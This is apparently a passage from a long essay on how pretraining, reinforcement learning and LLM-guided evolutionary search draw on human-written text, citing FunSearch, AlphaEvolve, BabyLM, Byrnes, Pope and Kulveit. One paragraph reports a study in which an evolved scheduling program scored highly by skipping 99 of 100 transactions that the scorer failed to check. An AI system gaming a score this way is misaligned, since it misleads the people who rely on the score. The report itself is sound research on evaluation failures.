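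When Shen and colleagues had little computation to divide between pretraining and reinforcement learning, they got the best results by putting nearly all of it into pretraining, because extra reinforcement learning did not make up for a weak starting model. As the amount of computation grew, further pretraining helped less. For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent.

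The division is different when the aim is to find a solution within 16 tries (pass@16). For the larger models, reinforcement learning barely changed pass@16, while more pretraining often raised it further. All these models had gone through supervised fine-tuning, so this result fits the sharpening that Bansal and colleagues saw after the same stage.

Reinforcement learning sometimes did more than sharpen the model's existing distribution over moves. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves that already had a high probability.

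The average penalty predicted results well here, although Chen and colleagues found it unreliable. This may be because the chess models all learned from the same kind of data and the score measured success on a single try. The penalty predicted success over several tries less well, at least before reinforcement learning.

Chess has a tiny vocabulary and allows exact checking, so the numbers won't carry over to language models, but the pattern may. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with a billion parameters, using 14 copies saved at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of training on mostly maths text. Nobody has yet published a comparable test at the scale of the leading models. The straight-line trend also breaks down when a model nears the top score.

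### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns from differences between the scores of the answers in a group. If every answer scores zero, every answer is average and the update is zero. *POPE* (2026) points out that a model can then keep sharpening on easy problems while learning nothing from the hard ones.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much coverage a model needs by rewarding it only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that already produced the line about 3.5 per cent of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5 per cent never learned it. The threshold will vary with the task and the number of samples, but coverage has to be high enough for successes to occur during training.

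As with the clicking lock, a reward for partial progress can remove this requirement. When Clay and colleagues gave credit for text that came close to the quotation, models could learn behaviour that they had almost never produced before. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) reports a related result for a simulated robot playing a tabletop game. It compares starting from random parameters with starting from imitation. When the reward counted only goals, imitation cut the share of episodes that ended with the robot's peg in its own goal from 34 to 13 per cent, though two of five runs collapsed. When the reward also gave credit for intermediate progress, imitation added nothing.

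Partial credit is hard to give if nobody knows how to recognise a promising step. One common approach estimates a step's value by having a model finish the answer from there several times and counting the successes. This may not help if the model never succeeds. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters a map of ten branches, each ten points long, that met at a central point. The model never managed to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint.

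The researchers tried ordinary reinforcement learning and three methods meant to help when success is rare, two that scored individual steps and one that encouraged varied answers. All four ended with a success rate of zero. The step scores were also zero, because no continuation reached the right endpoint from any intermediate step. When a stronger model supplied the continuations, about half the steps received a useful score, but the model being trained ended up repeating characters. On a smaller map with three branches, where the model began with a success rate of about 20 per cent, all four methods worked.

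Adding easier problems to the training set did help. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of maps with five branches of five points, which the model could sometimes solve. Trained with the same ordinary reinforcement learning as before, the model learned the smaller maps and then the large ones.

The easier problems had to require the same skills as the large map. When the maps had only two branches, the model learned to explore two and stop. When the branches were two points long, it learned to look up the answer without tracing a path. Neither habit helped on the large map. Training on a mixture of all the sizes worked, so the researchers didn't need to know the right difficulty in advance. They tested one model on one artificial task, using their own versions of some of the methods.

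Many real training sets contain problems that a model fails on every attempt. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition maths problems. Some such failures occur because the answer reaches a length limit, not because the model can't solve the problem. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that the share of hard problems for one larger model fell from 33.1 to 10.6 per cent when its answers could run to about 64,000 tokens instead of 16,000.

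Changing the form of a question can also help. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) found that training directly on problems the model never solved in 64 samples brought little or no improvement. Rewriting the same problems in easier formats raised the success rate, and the model could then transfer some of what it learned to the original versions.

All these remedies require a model that already succeeds at something related. Prakash and Buvanesh's model could read the map and write a legible path before reinforcement learning began. A network with random parameters could do neither, which is the cold start problem Karpathy described.

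## Language models as the source of variation in evolutionary algorithms

Reinforcement learning changes the model after each round of attempts, whereas an evolutionary algorithm can leave the model unchanged and improve a collection of candidate solutions. Programmers used such algorithms long before language models existed, with random edits serving as mutations. If a language model proposes the edits instead and everything else stays the same, the difference in results measures how much imitating human programmers helps the search.

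### Random edits and proposed edits

One common test problem is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The evolving candidates are computer programs that output an arrangement of circles. The loop has five steps:

1. A person writes a simple starting program and a scorer. The scorer runs a program, checks that its circles fit, and adds up the radii.
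2. The algorithm picks a parent from the stored programs, usually favouring those with high scores.
3. A mutation step changes the parent's code to make a new program.
4. The scorer runs the new program and gives it a score.
5. The algorithm stores the new program with its score and returns to step 2.

In the classical version, step 3 mutates the parent at random. *Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution* (2025) points out that this in effect treats all the candidates one edit away from the parent as equally likely, whether or not the edit makes sense. With a language model, the algorithm instead prompts the model for an improvement, giving it the parent, a few other good programs and their scores. The model gives most of its probability to edits that a programmer might make.

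Suppose a program has 200 tokens and each could be any of 50 symbols. There are 9,800 ways to change one token, about 48 million ways to change two, and about 7 × 10^17 ways to change five. As with the lock, a random search has almost no chance of getting all five right unless partial progress raises the score. A programmer who renames a variable changes every line that uses it, and the training data of a model trained on code contains many examples of this.

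Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, trace the use of language models as a source of variation to Joel Lehman and colleagues' 2022 paper *Evolution through Large Models*. Lehman and colleagues took a short program that computes the parity of four digits, added between one and five bugs, and counted how often a single mutation fixed them all. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and random mutation never fixed all five. The language model's success rate dropped noticeably only at five bugs. Its training data included records of changes programmers had made to their code, as well as finished programs.

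The test was small, and the bugs were the kind that programmers often fix. Lehman and colleagues also ran the full loop on programs that design walking robots for a simulated world, a domain the model had not seen in pretraining. The loop produced hundreds of thousands of working examples, which they used to train another model.

### FunSearch and the value of the model

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop to open problems in mathematics. One problem was to find large cap sets, which are selections of points with no three in a line, from a grid with three positions along each dimension. In eight dimensions, where the grid has 6,561 points, the system, FunSearch, raised the record from 496 points to 512, although only 4 of 140 runs reached 512.

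The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* contains the most useful comparison of language-model edits with random ones. The task was to build a symmetric "admissible set", whose full size is 3,003. The researchers removed or replaced one part of FunSearch at a time and ran each version five times.

| Version of FunSearch | Runs that found the full set |
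|---|---|
| Complete, with Google's code model Codey | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| A different code model, StarCoder | 0 of 5 |
| One population instead of several separate "islands" | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (the same starting prompt every time) | 0 of 5 |
| No human-written frame around the evolving function | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

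Neither StarCoder nor random edits produced a set of the full size, but their results differed greatly. StarCoder's sets were still big enough to improve on the best earlier mathematical bound. Random edits never came within 240 of the full size, even after 50 million programs, while Codey's two successful runs needed no more than about 2.5 million. On this problem, random edits would therefore have needed at least 20 times as many candidates as Codey. The true factor could be far larger, because the random runs had stopped improving.

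The researchers gave random mutation an advantage in this comparison by designing the list of possible edits by hand and adjusting it so that it could in principle reproduce FunSearch's best programs. Even so, they kept finding operations they had left out. Random edits still did better than the researchers expected, which they credit to the evolutionary loop and to the human-written frame that confined the search to one short function.

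A model's edit costs much more than a random one, and somebody has to train the model first. The supplement estimates that one experiment of two million programs costs roughly $800 to $1,400 and uses about 0.5 per cent of the energy it took to train StarCoder. Once trained, however, a model can work on any number of problems.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended FunSearch's method from a single function of 10 to 20 lines to whole files with hundreds of lines. It used two of Google's general-purpose Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones. FunSearch needed millions of samples from its model, whereas AlphaEvolve needed thousands.

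AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and nobody had improved on it in this setting for 56 years. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the computing resources in Google's data centres.

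Better models explain only part of the fall from millions of candidates to thousands. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Most of the evolving programs searched for constructions instead of outputting one directly. Each had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. One call to the language model could therefore start a conventional search that went through millions of constructions using little compute, and the count of candidates includes none of them.

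Georgiev and colleagues also tried a weaker model, which cost 15 to 30 times less per token. On a fairly easy problem about an inequality, it needed only about twice as many calls, so it beat the published record for less money. On a harder problem, it failed to find the most elaborate constructions. Novikov and colleagues likewise got clearly worse results on matrix multiplication when they used only a small model.

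Later systems needed even fewer candidates. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) narrowly beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing after fewer than 150 program evaluations. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) lists the successive records as 2.634, 2.63586 and 2.63598. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records on related packing problems for $28, using a single script that keeps only the best candidate so far and calls the model once per iteration.

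In all these systems the model stays fixed. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) instead trained the model during the search in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. Their system, TTT-Discover, generates 512 solutions to one problem, applies a step of reinforcement learning, and repeats this 50 times, which produces 25,600 candidates and costs about $500. The training objective favours the best solution over the average one, since a discovery needs to happen only once. On a problem about overlapping sets posed by Paul Erdős, where lower scores are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the human record from 0.380927 to 0.380924. TTT-Discover reached 0.380876, an improvement about 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. It also produced a program for a graphics chip that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry.

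Such gains may not require changing the model. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) kept the model fixed and let it accumulate written lessons from earlier attempts. This scored better than training the model during the search in every setting tested, across three models and five mathematical tasks. With one small model it also used over 80 per cent less computation. Both approaches feed the results of selection back into the model that generates variation, either as changed parameters or as text.

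### What selection still contributes

A language model can suggest an edit that looks sensible but makes the program worse. The scorer detects such edits and allows improvements to accumulate. The changes behind AlphaEvolve's matrix result, for example, took 15 successive mutations. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, results on both of their test problems were clearly worse.

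With stronger models, the advantage of an elaborate evolutionary system is less certain. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, at $20 per problem. One method, best-of-N sampling from Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, regardless of their scores, matched or beat it on six.

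These methods still depend on an automatic score to pick the winner, but they do not repeatedly select good parents. Their success suggests that a good model can often reach in one step what earlier systems had to build up gradually. However, Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and every method on the $20 budget fell far short of AlphaEvolve at fitting as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions. The two simple methods reached 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve, probably with a much larger budget and more expert guidance, reached 593. *CodeEvolve* (2025) also found a benefit from evolution with a smaller open model. On the 26-circle problem, a naive version needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full method, and on a 32-circle version only the full method beat AlphaEvolve.

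Gideoni and colleagues found that human choices around the search could matter more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. It reached its published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, evolutionary search had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482.

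Selection can also reward solutions that nobody wanted. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on several tasks, including one to schedule 100 database transactions as quickly as possible. The best program scored more than four times as high as any earlier result because it scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99, which the scorer didn't check for. The system behind it produced a program that did this in two of its 40 runs, so someone who ran the system once would probably have missed the problem.

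### Whether human habits narrow the search

A model that proposes edits people would make may rarely propose any others. Gurkan and colleagues tested for this by removing selection. They had a model mutate a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. The programs, written in a simple language made for the purpose, steered an agent around a grid. To compare the programs' structures, they ignored details such as whether an instruction referred to left or right.

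The median chain of model edits visited about 10 different structures in 300 steps, while random mutation visited about 143. Most of the model chains found little new after the first 50 to 100 steps, and some ended up alternating between two programs.

The narrowing varied widely with the prompt and the model. Chains prompted for "exploratory modifications" averaged 140 structures, about the same as random mutation, while those prompted for "a small mutation" averaged 1.7. Among seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes stayed on one structure for the whole chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on visited up to 225. The comparison of models is weaker evidence because it used one chain for each combination of model and prompt.

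Variety has no value by itself. FunSearch's random edits could also have produced endless new programs, but they stopped making progress. Gurkan and colleagues did not measure whether any of the programs in their study were useful. Their artificial language is also much rarer in training data than Python. They left open how far selection would push a model out of its usual patterns.

FunSearch sometimes benefited from its narrow preference for programs that people might write. On a smaller admissible set, three of five runs found a full-sized solution, and all three solutions were symmetric, although fewer than 1 per cent of full-sized solutions are symmetric. Symmetric objects tend to have short descriptions in code, so the search reaches them early. The same preference would be a handicap if the best solution were irregular. Evolving programs that search for a solution partly avoids this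 problem, because an ordinary-looking search program can find an object that no person would have thought to write down.

Developers also add variety deliberately. FunSearch kept separate populations and periodically restarted the worst of them from the best programs in the others. With a single population, it found large sets but never the full one. Georgiev and colleagues noticed that a strong model alone sometimes did worse than a mixture that included cheaper models, perhaps because the weaker models' suggestions were different enough to make up for their lower average quality. Another source of variety is human work that the model does not use unprompted. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), evolution from the model's own knowledge raised the score on a molecular prediction task only from 0.791 to 0.797. When the system also searched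 the research literature for ideas, the score reached 0.815.

None of these experiments identified a good solution that random mutation found and a language model missed. Such a solution would be the most direct evidence of a drawback to using language models, but one is hard to find on difficult problems, where random mutation seldom produces good solutions.

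## How much of the work of evolution and culture reaches the model

A language model can improve a program because its training data contains methods that programmers took decades to develop. But programming is a recent product of culture, and most of the trial and error behind human intelligence happened before anyone could write. We can start to judge how much of that work a model inherits by looking at the quantities of information and computation involved.

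### Counting information and computation

Most of the figures in this comparison are back-of-envelope estimates, and several could be wrong by a factor of ten.

The human genome's 3.1 billion base pairs, at 2 bits each, hold about 775 megabytes, close to Cotra's figure. Perhaps a tenth of the genome is under selection, meaning that changes there affect survival or reproduction. That leaves roughly 80 megabytes as the genetic result of evolutionary search. Llama 3's training text has 15 trillion tokens, which at about four characters each is roughly 60 terabytes.

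| | Information | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic evolution | 775 MB in the genome, perhaps 80 MB under selection | 10^41 |
| Human culture | at least the 60 TB of text in a large training corpus | up to 10^35 |
| One large training run | reads about 60 TB | 10^27 |

The corpus is nearly 80,000 times the size of the genome. Raw file size exaggerates how much information text contains, but a fairer count gives a similar ratio. At the earlier rough figure of 3 bits per token, the corpus carries about 5.6 terabytes of information, some 70,000 times as much as the part of the genome under selection. Most of what an educated adult knows therefore can't be in the genes, and a model that learns from text has access to far more information than any animal inherits genetically.

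But the amount of information is a poor measure of how hard it was to find. The combination of the 20-dial lock is only 66 bits, yet a blind search for it takes 10^20 tries. An ordinary sentence of 22 tokens carries about as much information, and anyone can write one. Some of the genome's 80 megabytes may have been as hard to find as the combination, while much of the 60 terabytes was as easy to produce as the sentence. The genome also omits everything evolution found in species that left no descendants.

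Comparing computation gives almost the opposite picture. All the human thought behind culture took at most about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the evolution anchor. By this measure, culture is a small addition to the genetic search, yet it produced nearly everything in a library.

The evolution anchor doesn't measure difficulty either, because it counts all the computation in animals' nervous systems, and most of that went into ordinary living. If every animal in history had lived twice as long, with the same number alive at any time, the total would still be 10^41 FLOP, but selection would have had half as many generations. The figure for culture has the same weakness, since very little of people's brain activity goes into inventing things.

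The two comparisons help show where imitation saves computation. A training run of 10^27 FLOP uses about a hundred-millionth of the computation behind culture, and its data includes a large part of culture's written record. No such record exists for the genetic search. People with evolved brains wrote the corpus, but it doesn't describe how those brains learn.

### What a model could inherit

The products of the two searches differ in kind, and each would have to reach a model by its own route.

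| What people have | Where it mainly comes from | How it could reach a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Culture | Text states it |
| Skills | Culture and practice, built on evolved abilities | Text shows the results and sometimes the steps |
| Habits of reasoning | Culture, with some evolved basis | Written arguments and worked solutions show them in use |
| A way of learning | Genes | Engineers write a different one, and pretraining may add another |
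| Drives | Genes, shaped by culture | Text expresses them |

Knowledge is the easiest thing to copy from text. A chemistry textbook states results that took generations of experiments, and a model that predicts the textbook well has to represent many of those results. Skills and habits of reasoning are harder to copy because the text has to show enough of the procedure, as in the parity experiments. Some of the structure that helps with skills and reasoning can also come from data that nobody wrote, which a later section discusses.

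A base model learns about drives only through their effects on what people write. It can continue a story about a starving sailor because hungry people have described hunger, but learning to predict the next token doesn't make it need food. Genes give an animal the drive itself, along with a body that the drive serves.

The way of learning is the hardest case, and the dispute over whether pretraining resembles evolution is mostly about it.

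### Evolution produced a learner

Steven Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that the usual comparison between evolution and AI training matches the wrong parts. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) The usual comparison likens training to natural selection, since both are automated searches, and the trained model to a brain that the search produces. Byrnes prefers to compare the genome with the code that engineers write to train a model. Training then corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and the trained model to an adult. In his comparison, no part of training corresponds to evolution, because engineers do that work when they write the code.

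Byrnes argues that automated search suits some problems better than others. A program that recognises trucks in photographs takes little computation to run, so a computer can test it millions of times. It is also too complicated to write by hand, since it has to recognise trucks of every shape and colour. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can take a supercomputer weeks to test once, but its principles are fairly simple, such as adjusting parameters to reduce error or expecting that what happened before may happen again. Byrnes therefore expected people to design the learning algorithm and leave the computer to learn everything else. Writing when GPT-3 was current, he took its success as strong evidence that an algorithm people understand can acquire a common-sense picture of the world.

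If Byrnes is right, imitation is only part of the reason developers could avoid using 10^41 FLOP. On his view, human text replaces much of the search that culture carried out, and human engineering much of the search for a way to learn, with gradient descent based little on how brains learn. Karpathy compared pretraining with evolution because it gives later learning a good starting point, while Byrnes compares it with a childhood because of how it works. Both comparisons can hold, since pretraining starts with a random network and has to do the work of both evolution and childhood.

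In one simulation, selection made small neural networks learn faster. The task was to learn a set of facts, for example that a canary can fly. In each of 4,000 generations, every network trained briefly by gradient descent, and those that then scored best were the most likely to have offspring. As in biology, the offspring inherited a slightly altered copy of their parent's initial parameters and nothing the parent had learned. Before training, the last generation was no better at the task than a random network, but it learned the facts in 148 passes through the data, while networks that had not evolved needed 1,597.

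Selection had improved how the networks learned without improving what they could do at birth. It also took a lot of computation. With 100 networks per generation and 100 training passes each, the search used about 40 million passes to save each later learner some 1,450, so it would take about 28,000 learners to save as many passes as the search used. The experiment measured the saving on one tiny task, with the same facts in every generation, so the networks may have become good at learning those facts in particular. It does show that a search can produce improvements that don't appear in behaviour at birth.

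Pretraining shapes a model's behaviour directly, and its loss does not reward the model for learning new things quickly. A model may still become a faster learner as a by-product. For example, pretraining helps with later reinforcement learning, and it can also produce models that learn from a prompt, as discussed below.

### How fast culture accumulates

Pope agrees with Byrnes that evolution is a poor guide to AI training, for a different reason. As described earlier, most of what animals learn dies with them, while human culture preserves some of it. The opening part of Pope's essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, estimates how much difference this makes:

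1. A brain makes at least two learning updates per second.
2. Over a generation of 20 years, that comes to about 1.2 billion updates. The genome gets one update in the same time.
3. Suppose only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture permanently.
4. Culture then advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genes do.

The result depends heavily on the third step, which is a deliberately cautious assumption. If one part in 100 million survived, culture would be only about 12 times as fast. The calculation also counts brain updates and genome updates as equal progress, although Pope thinks brain updates are probably worth more. It can't give an exact factor, but culture is plausibly faster than evolution, which helps explain how it could achieve so much with a millionth of the computation.

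More broadly, Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. Billions of times more effort went into learning within lifetimes than into changing genomes, but animals passed on almost none of what they learned. Developers put most of their computation into one large model and keep the result. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect a sudden rise in AI abilities like the one humans had after culture spread.

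In *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit replied that Pope's account of animals is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals have many ways to pass on more than genes. Young animals copy their parents, mothers influence their offspring chemically before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit puts particular weight on mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. They make up about 10 per cent of neurons in two regions of the monkey brain, and Kulveit takes them as evidence of a large capacity for imitation. It is odd that earlier animals gained so little from imitation if it was available and so valuable.

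Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of a second search, in which ideas competed and spread between brains. This search found fire, symbolic communication and trade between specialists. To show why capacity might not be what mattered, he imagines a world in which repeating a particular 128-bit string raises a person's fitness by 50 per cent. Our ancestors could have had more than enough capacity to pass on the string and still lacked it until somebody found it by chance.

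One reader objected that none of the animal channels can carry much general knowledge without symbolic language. The objection seems right about quantity, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because language may have been the kind of discovery Kulveit has in mind. Mirror neurons are also weaker evidence than he suggests, because a neuron that responds to a seen action doesn't prove that the animal can learn a new action by watching.

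The disagreement matters less for language models than for forecasts of sudden progress. Text is valuable on Pope's account because it preserves so much of what people learned, and on Kulveit's because it contains a few discoveries that changed everything after them. A model trained on a large corpus gets both the accumulated knowledge and those few discoveries, provided that people wrote them down.

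### Learning from as many words as a child hears

Training a model on no more language than a child gets is one way to find out what the model has not inherited. Teams do this in BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023. Its organisers note that DeepMind's model Chinchilla was trained on more than 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times the roughly 100 million words a child of that age has heard.

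These ratios overstate how inefficient the models are, because they leave out what a child sees, touches and does, and because a model that has read trillions of words also knows some law, medicine and computer programming. BabyLM is a better test because it limits the training data and then checks abilities that children also have. The 2026 rules, in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), allow up to 100 million words in the main English contest and 10 million in a smaller one.

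Grammar has attracted the most attention because of an old argument by the linguist Noam Chomsky. He reasoned that children hear too few sentences to rule out every wrong set of rules, so they must be born with constraints on which rules they consider. For example, a child turns "The boy who is laughing is tall" into the question "Is the boy who is laughing tall?", which moves the "is" of the main clause to the front. Moving the first "is" instead would produce "Is the boy who laughing is tall?" Both rules work on short sentences like "The boy is tall", which make up most of what a child hears.

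*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares results from BabyLM and related research. The usual test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and measures how often a model assigns the higher probability to the correct one. Random choice scores 50 per cent. The best model scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after training on 100 million, while individual people score about 90 per cent. Children reach adult-like grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

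The gap is much wider on the constructions that Chomsky's argument is about. A small model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on a test of these constructions. Models stayed close to chance at forming questions, and increasing the data from 10 to 50 million words did not help. Most of the models also had an advantage over children, because they went through the same text between three and ten times.

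Bazin and colleagues also found that models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on that much Wikipedia, though results from other studies were mixed. The researchers conclude that children and language models learn in different ways. They don't conclude that grammar requires inborn rules, because the failure of current models doesn't prove that every model without such rules would fail.

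The most recent official results support the same conclusion. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in the 100-million-word contest beat the previous year's winning design, which averaged 43.5 overall when retrained as a baseline. The best official entry averaged 36.6. In the 10-million-word contest, the two best entries scored 42.3 and the best baseline 37.4. Some models trained on 100 million words or fewer did about as well on the BLiMP grammar test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but all of them remained below people on a set of language-understanding tasks. Large models may therefore need much of their extra text for knowledge and understanding, and rather little of it for basic grammar.

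As of 8 September, the best public score in the 10-million-word contest for 2026 was 42.25, reported in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The eight best entries from other teams scored between 40.67 and 41.80. The score averages nine measures, including two of how closely a model's behaviour matches human reading and word learning, so it isn't a percentage of human ability. Nor is it comparable with the 2025 averages, which weighted the measures differently.

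The individual tests are more informative. Among these ten models, including two from Yang and colleagues' team:

- BLiMP scores ranged from 67 to 73 per cent. The earlier 81 per cent came from a year with no limit on how often a model could reread its text, which probably explains part of the difference.
- On a test of keeping track of objects as they move between boxes, scores ranged from 17 to 29 per cent. With five possible answers, as in the 2025 version, guessing would give 20.
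- On everyday physical common sense, scores ranged from 36 to 41 per cent, and guessing would give 37.5.

Yang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for such failures. Suppose a passage says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box. If the words next to a blank usually reveal what belongs in it, a model can fill most blanks without using the earlier sentence about the move. Qiushi Engine, the AI research system that ran their whole project, trained its final model with more of the nearby clues hidden and the source passage left visible. This and some related changes raised the overall score from 42.02 to 42.25, closing very little of the gap.

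Giving models other kinds of input that children get has not closed the gap either. In 2025 the organisers ran a contest for models that learned from pictures as well as text, and the only entry scored below the baselines. Another contest let small models learn from the feedback of larger ones, but its scores were generally lower than those of models trained on 100 million words of ordinary text. The 2026 rules allow such feedback in the main contests, so a high score may now depend partly on the trillions of words the larger model was trained on. This makes the contests a less clean test of learning from the amount of language a child gets.

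None of this identifies what the models are missing. Children might have inborn rules of grammar, a better general way of learning, or more useful experience with people and objects. The first two would be products of genetic evolution that the models haven't gained from next-token prediction.

Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, argues that the competition gives models too little data for a fair comparison, because a long history of selection has shaped a child's brain, while a network starts from random parameters. Grimmer estimates that a single line of descent, hearing 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years, would have heard about 730 billion words. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so language models began to succeed with roughly as much language as a human lineage would have heard.

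The numbers are close, but evolution kept far less information from the words than pretraining does. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, whereas selection depends only on whether someone left descendants, which is much more like the pass-or-fail score in reinforcement learning. If half of each generation failed to reproduce, a simple estimate is one bit per generation. Over 4,000 generations of 25 years, that comes to 500 bytes, compared with several hundred gigabytes in the words themselves. Sexual reproduction can make selection considerably more efficient, but not enough to store what all those people heard. Evolution could only have used the experience to improve how children learn. Grimmer proposes doing the same with networks by selecting for fast learning across many training runs. At present, engineers choose the learning algorithm by hand.

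### Learning from the prompt

Large models do have one quick way of learning that nobody programmed into them, called in-context learning. If a prompt explains the rules of an invented card game, a model can often play a legal move straight away, although its parameters haven't changed. Pretraining encourages this because writers often introduce new names, definitions and notation and then use them in the rest of the document. A model that can pick these up as it reads predicts the later text better.

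The ability to learn from a prompt seems to need far more text than a child hears. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test the 2025 BabyLM models by prompting them, which would have taken less computation than training them separately for each task. They dropped the idea because models trained on so little data did not learn reliably from a prompt. They cite a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and colleagues of "induction heads", parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. These formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times BabyLM's limit of 100 million words.

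In-context learning is therefore a partial substitute for the learning ability that genes give a child. The model acquires it through expensive training on the way people organise writing, and can then learn some things from a handful of examples. Byrnes accepts that GPT-3 does something like learning as it processes a prompt, but doubts that this is enough for general intelligence. A person who notices that two beliefs conflict can work out a better view and build on it for years. Byrnes writes that without such lasting changes, human thought would be like an amnesiac's.

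Kulveit makes the same complaint with a simple test. If you explain something new to GPT-4 and then ask about it in a new chat, the explanation is gone, because it was only in the first chat's prompt.

Developers can work around this by saving text, as in the experiments in the previous section, where a fixed model kept written lessons from its earlier attempts. These notes let one attempt build on another, much as writing let human generations build on each other. They also share writing's limitation, since they can keep only what the model can put into words.

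## What human-written text leaves out about thinking

A model that keeps notes can save only what it can put into words, and the people who wrote its training data had the same limitation. The second premise of the shortcut argument, that text records the results of evolution and culture, is true of a great many results, but writers leave out much of the thinking behind them. Their reasons matter, because a fact that nobody bothered to mention is far easier to recover than a skill that nobody can describe.

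### Failed attempts

Andrew Wiles began working on Fermat's Last Theorem in 1986 and completed the proof in 1994. His main paper has 109 pages, a little over one for each month of work. Its introduction describes how he found the proof, but most mathematical papers give only the argument that worked.

Published proofs usually leave out failed attempts because readers don't need them to check the result, journals have limited space, and few people enjoy publicising their mistakes. Many attempts are never written down because the mathematician rejects them after a few seconds' thought. Nobody knows how many ideas a typical proof took, but automated searches record how many candidates they try. FunSearch's successful runs on the admissible-set problem went through as many as 2.5 million programs, and someone who sees only the winning program learns nothing about the others.

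A reader who only wants the result doesn't need the failed attempts, just as someone with the 20 correct settings for the lock doesn't need a list of wrong combinations. But solving a new problem takes a sense of which approaches look promising and when to give one up. A finished proof contains only useful steps, so a model that learns only from such proofs never sees how to recover from a wrong one, just as the program that learned to drive from a careful driver never saw how to get back to the middle of the lane.

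Some writing preserves failed attempts. Programmers keep histories of their changes, and people on forums correct one another's attempts. In the Polymath projects, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers started in 2009, people work on open problems together in public blog comments. So people can write down their failed attempts, at least in part, but they seldom have a reason to.

### Skills that people cannot describe

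The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He used the term tacit knowledge for what people know and use but cannot, or do not, put into words. For example, he noted that we can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others without being able to say how.

Another was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, and the turn brings the bicycle upright again. In a steady turn, the radius r depends on the speed v and the angle of lean θ:

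r = v² / (g tan θ)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 4 metres per second, a cyclist leaning 5 degrees turns with a radius of about 19 metres. At half that speed and the same lean, the radius is under 5 metres. Cyclists adjust for this without knowing the formula.

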